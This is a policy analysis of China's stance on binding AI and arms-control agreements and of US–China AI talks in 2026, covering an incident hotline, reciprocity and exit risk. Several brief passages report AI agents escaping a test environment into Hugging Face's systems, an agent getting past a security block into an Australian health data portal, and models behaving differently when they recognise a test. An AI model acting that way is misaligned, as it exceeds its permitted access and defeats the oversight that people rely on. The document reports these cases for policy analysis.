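If American withdrawals had made Beijing want binding commitments, its requests should have become firmer after Trump took office in 2017.

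| Subject | Before 2017 | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first use | Draft treaty, 1994 | Treaty or political statement, 2024 |
| Weapons in space | Treaty elements, 2001; draft treaty, 2008, updated 2014 | The same draft |
| Autonomous weapons | Binding protocol on use, 2016 | Ban on "unacceptable" systems and a legal instrument on "acceptable" ones, 2024 |
| Other military AI | No treaty proposal | Ethical guidelines; endorsed one non-binding summit text and declined two |
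| Civilian AI | No treaty proposal | Non-binding initiative, 2023, and action plan, 2025 |

China's position on legally binding rules has hardly changed for space and has softened for nuclear first use. On autonomous weapons, China still wants a binding text and now proposes legal rules for a wider range of systems, but it has also attached more conditions. For civilian AI, the newest subject, China has written only non-binding texts, even though it wrote them after watching the United States leave all three main agreements.

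Distrust might instead make treaties seem less worthwhile to China, which would fit its softer position on nuclear first use. But China has not given up on a space treaty, and a simpler explanation for Sun's offer is that other governments would find a statement easier to accept.

Another possibility is that China seeks binding rules where they would hold back an American lead. This explanation fits the space treaty and, more loosely, the treaty on nuclear first use. It does not fit civilian AI, where American companies lead. A binding cap on the most powerful systems would restrain those companies first, yet China has not proposed one.

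Whether China asks for a binding treaty seems to depend on how much the treaty would restrict China itself. China had already given up nuclear first use. The space draft would let it keep its ground-launched missiles, and China's definition of a fully autonomous weapon excludes almost everything its armed forces might want. A cap on AI training would bind Chinese companies too, and checking compliance would probably mean letting foreigners inspect Chinese data centres. China rejected a wider INF treaty for much the same reason, and the United States was no more willing to limit its own missiles on ships and aircraft.

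Beijing's preference for UN forums also explains some of the record. China can seek the support of many developing countries in the General Assembly, and it can block anything it dislikes in bodies that work by consensus. But this preference explains where China wants to negotiate better than how binding it wants the result to be. China favours the UN both for its space treaty and for its non-binding ideas about civilian AI, but it sent its draft on nuclear first use directly to four other governments.

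No prominent Chinese official or scholar appears to have argued publicly that an AI agreement must be a treaty because the United States left the Paris Agreement or the Iran deal. Jiang He, who wrote the fullest legal analysis of the withdrawals, does not discuss AI and puts more hope in soft law. Officials may make the argument in private, but if the Chinese government wanted binding AI rules for this reason, it would benefit from saying so publicly, since American withdrawals are already a common subject of its propaganda.

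### A week in November 2026

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

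The essay is better evidence of how seriously people near the leadership take the danger than of what kind of agreement they want. Fear of losing control of AI could justify a strict treaty, but it could also justify domestic rules, joint research or a hotline, none of which requires a treaty.

Two meetings that month showed that a binding text was still far from being on offer. The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair its committee on the subject, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol over two years, with fifteen days of talks in each, and finishing it by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted twenty-five days and a draft in 2027.

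The conference agreed to much less when it ended on 21 November. A group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The previous mandate, from 2023, also required experts to work on an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The new mandate therefore moves states closer to an agreed text but leaves its legal force undecided.

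Russia led the opposition and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, says that diplomats accused Russia of deliberately wasting time but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. It also lists China among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol.

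China risked little by showing that willingness. Any party can block a decision under the consensus rule, which China itself defends, so Beijing could agree while Moscow and Washington objected, and nobody had to settle whether the protocol would use China's narrow definition. China does have a respectable argument for consensus, because a treaty adopted over American objections would not bind the United States unless it chose to join. But requiring consensus to keep the United States involved also allows it to block the treaty.

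Meanwhile, Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen for a summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. On 17 November, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the officials' meetings, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI issues, including safe deployment (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026).

Two days later Trump told the assembled leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology's development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026), published by the French site Journal du Net, described this as a rejection of all international governance of AI. That may slightly overstate his position, since the US delegation in Geneva was still discussing voluntary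 norms on weapons that week, but his objection to binding global rules was clear.

According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi wanted Washington and Beijing to work together on the security risks of AI and argued that humans must stay in charge of it. Governments can coordinate in this way without a treaty. If binding rules were one of Xi's priorities, he passed up an obvious opportunity to ask for them, because a public demand could easily have embarrassed Trump, who was certain to refuse. But Xi was hosting the summit and wanted it to go well, so his restraint does not prove that he doesn't care whether an agreement is legally binding.

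### What a binding text would add

A binding agreement can require notice before a party leaves. Under the CCW's unusually strong clause, a party must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the fighting is over. A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore be harder to leave in wartime, when a government would most want to, than the INF Treaty was, which required six months' notice.

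Notice of withdrawal would help less with a limit on training powerful AI systems, because the departing state can prepare during the notice period, as Fu Cong suggested Washington had done before it left the INF Treaty. If an AI treaty limited only training, American companies could use the notice period to build data centres and gather data, then begin training on the day the treaty lapsed. Chinese companies could do the same, but with fewer advanced chips they would probably fall behind. A negotiator worried about this would want the treaty to restrict preparations too, or to require warning well before a party was ready to train.

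A legally binding agreement can also be politically harder to leave at home, though this did not keep Trump in the Paris Agreement. A Senate vote or a statute would give an AI treaty firmer domestic support, but a president who opposes global rules will not send the Senate a treaty containing them. For now, the most Beijing could hope for is an executive agreement or a political commitment.

A treaty would restrict China as well. China could abandon a political commitment on the day the United States stopped complying. Under a treaty, it would generally have to give notice of withdrawal or show that the United States had committed a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify suspending the treaty. If the United States gave notice but kept complying until it left, China would have to keep complying during that period too. A state that expects its partner to leave may therefore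 prefer a looser agreement, unless the treaty lets it suspend its own limits as soon as the other side gives notice.

Governments could try to forbid exit altogether. European powers tried this in London in 1871, after Russia renounced the limits on its forces in the Black Sea. They declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties, and then released Russia from the limits.

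The World Health Organization's constitution has no withdrawal clause. Jiang notes that the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined. The Soviet Union, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria had no such reservation. When they left, the organisation refused to recognise their exit and listed them as "inactive members", but it could not make them take part.

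## Reciprocity in the US–China AI talks

Reciprocity can protect a state against a partner leaving an agreement, even without a treaty. If each side keeps its commitments only while the other does, a government that expects its partner to leave never risks much at once. Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders or officials discussed AI in Geneva, Lima, Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen. They have agreed to keep talking, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has accepted a limit on how powerful its companies' AI systems may become.

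### From Geneva to New York

At their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *中美AI “拐点”？* (Lu, 2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, they discussed AI's risks and its global governance. The two governments issued separate accounts afterwards. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry.

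That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the nuclear commitment, so neither can easily deny it. But the commitment required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision, and they did not agree on a way to verify compliance.

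The Geneva talks lapsed after one session, but China lost little because it had given up nothing to get them. In October 2026, CCTV still listed the Lima commitment among the steps that led to the current talks, so at least Chinese state media do not treat it as having ended when Biden left office.

Trump and Xi agreed on new AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI issues into a more pragmatic framework. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that two months later the governments had announced few details. It also quoted Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, who argued that without talks the United States would lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to be careful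 about what the delegation disclosed.

On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and vice-premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. The agenda included AI, trade and critical minerals, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported.

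Trade and finance officials now run the AI talks. Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese technology blogger, argues in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) that Washington gave the subject to the Treasury because it sees AI accidents as a risk to economic security. The arrangement gives the talks a regular schedule, but it also means a tariff dispute could stop discussions about safety.

According to Wang, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies on 8 September of training their models on the outputs of American companies' models. Beijing rejected the charge the next day but still attended the talks in New York. In 2024, by contrast, China had suspended arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. The most valuable concession the United States could make is on chip export controls, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were not on the agenda.

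### Two accounts of one agreement

At the end of Xi's state visit in September, the two governments published separate lists of results, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's eight-point *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the AI passages from both governments' English versions, which differ slightly.

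| | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The name itself | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of a new name |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

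Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because, he says, it makes the technology sound fake. The White House announced that Xi had accepted the replacement term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But Xinhua's eight points use the ordinary Chinese term for AI throughout. According to Wang, when reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the new name, it said it respected the American wording. Wang points out that this is different from adopting it.

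The disagreement does no harm now, because the White House uses the two terms for the same technology. Many researchers, however, use "superintelligence" only for systems that far exceed human abilities. If a later administration read "SI incidents" that way, it could argue that the agreement did not cover an accident with an ordinary AI system. A definition in the text would have prevented that, but neither government published one.

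### Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent described the American agenda to the National Committee on US–China Relations. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. China's public summary did not list testing or human judgment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

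On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent announced on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described the understanding more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The broad version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the narrow one might not.

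Beijing's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), contains neither version. Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. He does not mention weapons or armed forces, and Xinhua presents the remark as his own view, not as something the two leaders agreed. Trump asks for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence", a different term from Xi's. By this account, the two sides did agree to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

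The leaders may have reached an understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a military commitment. China has not publicly contradicted him, but it did publish the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, so its silence this time is a reason for doubt. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Each government could therefore deny having broken it, whatever its forces did.

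It is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, 2026). As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit nor the AsiaOne report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. On 24 November a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), still described the dialogue as set for that month but did not report that it had taken place.

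Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count what Trump and Xi said about AI in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. If no exchange took place that month, both governments missed a deadline they had set themselves in September, though the delay would have done neither side much harm.

### What the two governments mean by reciprocity

Both governments describe the relationship they want as reciprocal, and the Americans appear to have put the word into the joint formula first. After the Beijing summit, the White House called for a relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity" in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two sides' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and found that Washington had emphasised deals and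 Beijing a doctrine. By September the Chinese text used its own formula, "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In Shenzhen, Xi called this a new meaning that he and Trump had given the relationship.

The Chinese word for reciprocity, *duideng* (对等), can also mean equality of standing. Chinese officials can use it to demand that Washington treat China as an equal, without proposing that either side may stop complying when the other does. On 28 September, spokesman Guo Jiakun said the AI dialogue would help build a relationship based on *duideng*, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. He did not mention the treaties that the United States had left.

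The appearance of reciprocity in a joint formula is weak evidence that China learned to insist on it from US withdrawals from agreements, because Trump has demanded reciprocity in trade for years. The AI talks have not tested this either, because so far each side has mainly offered conversation, which it can stop at any time without losing anything.

### An alert line without a threshold

American officials and executives have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was really an encrypted telegraph link. The two governments agreed on that link in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they communicated, and it opened that August. The AI channel may not be working yet. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV that he understood it had begun to operate, but the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called it a concept,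 according to Wang. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026).

Neither public text explains what counts as an incident. Wang, citing American media, writes that the channel is for events that could seriously threaten national security, such as an AI system committing sabotage on its own, helping someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or attacking critical infrastructure. Some limit of this kind is necessary, because if each government reported every case of an AI system escaping control, the serious ones would be hard to pick out. By Wang's figures, a British think tank recorded 1,664 such cases between February and 9 August 2026, and most did no real damage.

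The choice of test can determine whether one country should alert the other to an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Washington should have alerted Beijing if the test is loss of control, but could reasonably have stayed silent if the test is a threat to China's security.

The texts also leave open who applies the test. Wang warns that if one side alone decides what the other must report, it can use the channel to pressure the other whenever it likes. Washington could use a broad definition to oblige China to report accidents at Chinese laboratories, and a narrow one at home. He is worried about who writes the rules, not about Washington leaving. An American negotiator would have the same worry about a definition written in Beijing. Wang is a private commentator, not an official, and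 he goes too far when he writes that China has accepted the dialogue but not the hotline, since the Chinese text includes the channel.

Bessent has said either government should be able to warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models, but no published text requires anyone to send such a warning. A government can only warn of incidents it knows about, and private companies run most of the American systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past a security block and into an Australian government health data portal. According to CCTV, OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. China could hardly expect to hear sooner than an American ally did unless Washington first required companies to report such incidents promptly.

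The texts also do not provide for what happens if a side stays silent. The natural reciprocal response is to stop sending alerts too, but a government has to notice the silence first. Importers know the same day if a tariff cut fails to arrive, whereas a government that receives no alert cannot tell whether the other side hid an incident or had none to report. The two sides could reduce this problem by exchanging monthly reports, even when there are no incidents. A government that hid an incident would then have to lie about it, which is riskier than saying nothing. The reports would still not reveal an incident that left no trace abroad.

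The country receiving an alert may misread the incident or fail to answer. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, argues that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. According to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. American officials therefore have their own reason to doubt that a hotline would work when they needed it.

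### The Chinese cargo ship

The best-known argument for the channel is now based on a story about a Chinese cargo ship. The story comes from a CNN report published on 18 or 19 September 2026, days before Xi arrived in Washington. According to Wang, CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

In Wang's retelling, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot in the spring, during the US war with Iran, to help with a routine analysis of a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to the resulting report, the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, and the military called off the operation.

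CCTV quotes CNN reporter Zachary Cohen as saying that a late review had revealed the chatbot's part in the report and its mistake about the cargo. But in its own narration, CCTV mentions only a merchant ship and does not say it was Chinese. Wang reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, when asked, said it was not aware of the situation. Beijing made very little use of this example of American recklessness with AI, perhaps because Xi was about to visit.

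Wang treats the near miss as the reason for the channel, though he admits that neither government has connected the two. He notes that CNN published on the 18th, the New York talks opened on the 20th and the agreement followed on the 26th. These dates are weak evidence, because Trump and Xi had already agreed on AI talks in May and, according to Rudd, had also agreed on the channel in principle at that time.

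The case also shows the limits of what the two governments say they have agreed. Humans were involved throughout, so the boarding would have met Bessent's condition for military AI. Some of them accepted the chatbot's claim and acted on it before one person's judgement stopped the operation. The channel might not have helped either, because Washington would have had to tell Beijing, unprompted, that it had almost boarded a Chinese ship by mistake. A line between the two militaries would suit such a case better, and in September the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

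### What the chance of an exit does to a bargain

Suppose, in an invented example, that China makes a concession worth 100 to it, once and for good. In return the United States provides something worth 30 to China every year. At the start of each year, before paying, Washington may leave, with probability *p*. China receives the first payment only if the United States stays for one year, the second only if it stays for two, and so on:

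expected return = 30(1 − *p*) + 30(1 − *p*)² + 30(1 − *p*)³ + … = 30(1 − *p*)/*p*

If *p* is 1/8, the expected return is 210, more than twice what China gave up. If *p* is 1/4, the expected return is 90, which is less than China gave up. China breaks even when *p* is 3/13, or about 23% a year. The calculation overstates the deal's value because it counts a payment in ten years as worth as much as one today.

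Now suppose the two sides swap smaller things each year, at the same moment. China gives something worth 25 and receives something worth 30, so it gains 5 in every year the swap takes place, whatever *p* is. If Washington leaves, China keeps the 25 it would have given.

| Yearly chance of a US exit | Chance of an exit within four years | Expected net gain, single concession | Expected net gain, yearly swap |
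|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 41% | 110 | 35 |
| 1/4 | 68% | −10 | 15 |

With these numbers, the swap is better for China only if the yearly chance of an exit, *p*, is above 20%. Below that, the swap is safer but gives China less than the larger bargain would. If a president had a 50% chance of leaving in each four-year term, with the risk spread evenly over the term, *p* would be about 16%, and the single concession would still return about 159. So a history of exits does not by itself make every front-loaded deal a bad one, because the result also depends on how much the other side offers and how soon it delivers.

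### Which AI measures the two sides could swap

A joint pause in training is the closest AI equivalent of the yearly swap. If both countries stopped their largest training runs for three months at a time and Washington refused to renew, Chinese companies could resume the same day. Each side would have lost three months, and the gap between them would be about the same, provided neither had used the pause to build more data centres. Such a swap is also fairer when the two sides are close. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

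Other measures leave something behind when the exchange stops.

| Measure | How the two sides could exchange it | What a side cannot get back |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | Together, for short renewable periods | Lost time |
| Incident alerts | As incidents occur | What each alert revealed |
| Safety testing methods | In matched batches | Everything already shared |
| Chips for limits on training | By shipment | Chips already delivered |
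| Inspections of data centres | Visit for visit | What the inspectors learned |
| Model weights, or software flaws nobody has fixed | Hardly at all | The whole secret |

Neither country can take back information it has shared, but this is not always a problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the Brookings Institution in October, suggested exchanges on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and on how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. If Chinese laboratories kept using an American method after the talks had collapsed, the United States would probably be safer for it. Sharing a list of weaknesses in a power grid's software would be more dangerous, because the other side could use it to attack. Many results fall between these two cases. For example, a test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon may also reveal which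 questions to ask the model to get that help.

Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed at the same event that the two sides begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and gradually share more. Each instalment would be small, and a government that stopped sharing would not receive the other's next instalment. Sheehan pointed out that such exchanges could improve safety without binding reciprocal limits. But small instalments cannot secure a large concession, such as permanently shutting down a laboratory or publishing a country's most valuable research, because the side making it has to trust the other for years afterwards.

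### Why inspection does little about exit

Most technical proposals for an AI agreement deal with cheating. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is one of the more detailed. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep enough records to prove to inspectors how it trained the model. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large training run.

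Such a scheme would be hard to build. Wang notes that inspectors and satellites can count warheads, but AI companies treat their models as trade secrets, and outsiders depend on what the companies choose to report. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data for it. He preferred standards and guidelines.

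In the example above, even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would only assure China that the United States was paying its 30 each year. It would not change *p*, the chance that a president openly announces an exit, as Trump did with the Iran deal.

Inspection does offer limited protection against a country leaving the agreement, in two ways. A record of compliance confirmed by inspectors makes it harder for a US president to cite cheating as the reason for leaving, as Washington did with the INF Treaty. Inspectors might also notice preparations for leaving, such as new data centres far larger than a country's permitted work requires, which would give the other side some warning.

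However, allowing inspections is a concession that a state cannot take back. Foreign inspectors would learn where China keeps its advanced chips, how many it has and how well they work, and would still know this if the United States left the agreement. A Chinese government that feared American withdrawal more than American cheating might therefore want fewer inspections than one that trusted the United States to stay. It would also have reason to open its data centres only as the United States opened its own.

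## How China protects itself against a US exit

The terms of an AI agreement can limit what China loses if the United States leaves, but China can also prepare outside the agreement, without American consent. It could fall back on its own chips, an international organisation that does not include the United States, foreign partners that use Chinese technology, and AI laboratories that no international rule restricts. Each of these hedges also helps China compete with the United States, sell its products or gain prestige, so they do not prove that Beijing distrusts American promises.

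### Chips and software

If Washington offered chips in return for limits on AI training, a later president could stop the sales. China would lose much less if it could make enough good chips itself, but the number it needs keeps growing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 graphics processors and cites experts who think a leading model could need millions by 2030.

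Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is a long way from meeting that demand. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Huawei's output depends mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output of computing power is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times, as Chinese memory production grows, and its lead in computing power per gigabyte to widen to 9 times. Nvidia's output would then be roughly 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

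Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits vertically, which fits more transistors onto a chip without the most advanced equipment. The first of its Ascend AI chips made this way will not arrive until 2030.

China's share of the world's computing capacity is hard to measure from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

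Chinese chips already run some popular AI models but are only beginning to train others, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. If the United States cut off chip sales, services that run on Chinese chips could continue.

Training is harder to move to Chinese chips, partly because of their software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, but says they can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost when they have to. Some already do, including the Chinese company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim in detail.

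A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has an obvious interest in saying so, but Nvidia reported selling no H20 chips in China in the quarter before the executive's statement, and Chinese AI companies carried on.

This hedge makes China's AI development slower and more expensive now. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, if the United States exported them in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. Every order that goes to Huawei instead, to build up a domestic industry, buys less computing power. A Chinese planner who expected American sales to continue would find those orders hard to justify on efficiency alone.

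### An organisation without Washington

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in attendance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026). Vietnam, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Brunei signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members. None is a Western country or a close Western ally, and India's World expects no such country to join.

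China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, before any other country did. Russia's government announced its acceptance twelve days later. The organisation was not yet fully working. On 9 November foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would push to get it into operation, according to Xinhua.

This agreement on civilian AI is binding, unlike the 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan, but it is still consistent with China's reluctance to accept binding limits. Xinhua's summary describes a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place "unnecessary constraints and limits" on any country's AI development. Members may also keep cooperating with anyone else. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some limits, but Xinhua gives no example of one.

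The same summary lists decision procedures and membership among the agreement's subjects but does not give the rules for voting or withdrawal. The voting rules will determine how far China can rely on the organisation. If every member has one vote and a majority decides, the others could outvote China in a body it founded, and if decisions need consensus, any member could block them. The withdrawal rules matter less because the United States has not joined, but they would matter if it pressed Indonesia or Brazil to leave.

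WAICO can do most of its planned work without the United States. Its main functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states. It is also outside the UN system, so it would lose no money if Washington stopped paying UN bodies. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI over strong US objections, as LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. A Chinese official could still conclude that an organisation outside the UN would be easier to run.

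WAICO cannot replace a US–China limit on the most powerful AI systems. The American companies that lead the field operate outside its membership, so its members' agreements would not bind them.

Little is known about how WAICO will pay for its work, according to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, a collection of comments from a Central European research institute. A Lawfare article that reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations argues that a new AI body without a solid funding plan would struggle to act. It cites the World Health Organization, whose uncertain finances have led critics to accuse it of pleasing donors instead of protecting health. If China pays for most of WAICO, the organisation will avoid depending on American money but will be open to the same accusation.

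WAICO could also easily fragment AI governance further, because it is another organisation outside the UN and has no Western members. Yet *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, justified the quick ratification by saying that AI governance is badly fragmented and lags behind the technology. Chinese officials answer that WAICO is a "useful supplement" to the UN, which they still call the main channel, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*.

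### Training courses and open-weight models

When the United States left the Iran deal, it pressed foreign companies to stop trading with Iran. If it left an AI agreement, it might ask other governments to stop buying Chinese AI. Governments that already rely on Chinese systems, and whose engineers trained on them, would have more to lose by complying.

China is building such ties through what it calls capacity-building. In 2024 it published a plan to help developing countries acquire AI infrastructure and technical skills. Xi has since promised them AI training and seminars, and WAICO's first priority is to provide more of both, along with joint research and policy exchanges. The programme is new, and offers of training are weak evidence of how many countries will come to depend on Chinese systems.

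Open-weight models may spread Chinese technology faster. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run it. No later American government could make users give those copies back. Hugging Face describes a growing link between these models and Chinese hardware, and suggests AI development could come to centre on China instead of the United States.

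These partners would give China only limited protection. Xinhua says WAICO members may cooperate with anyone, which also leaves them free to side with Washington. Chinese companies left Iran when they had to choose between it and the American market, and many WAICO members would face a similar choice.

Releasing open-weight models also has disadvantages for China. The developer gives up some revenue and lets competitors, including American ones, study its work. China also cannot withdraw a model once it is public, which is a problem if it later wants an AI agreement. If Washington and Beijing agreed in 2028 to restrict models that could help someone make a biological weapon, any such model a Chinese company had already released would remain in circulation.

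### Keeping its hands free

The simplest way for China to avoid losing from a US exit is to give up nothing beforehand. China regulates AI at home, but it has accepted no international limit on how powerful its systems may become. Its plans for WAICO let each member develop AI according to that member's own circumstances. A statement on AI by the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China and Russia, similarly combines respect for national sovereignty with "the concept of reciprocity in global AI governance", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

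China is fully protected against a US exit as long as neither side has accepted a limit that Washington could leave. It is less clear that Beijing is waiting for the United States to be bound before it accepts a limit itself. On nuclear weapons, Chinese officials want deep American cuts first, but neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 action plan offers to cap Chinese AI if the United States caps its own.

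A US exit would harm both countries. If advanced AI is as dangerous as the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 suggested, being free to build it would not protect China from an accident in an American laboratory or in one of its own.

### Distrust or rivalry

Chinese officials could settle the question of motive by saying that they are building a fallback because Washington breaks its promises. A hedge that China began or expanded soon after a US withdrawal would also point to distrust more clearly than one it had planned for years. So would a measure useful only if an agreement fails, such as a reserve of chips that China kept unused while a limit on training was in force.

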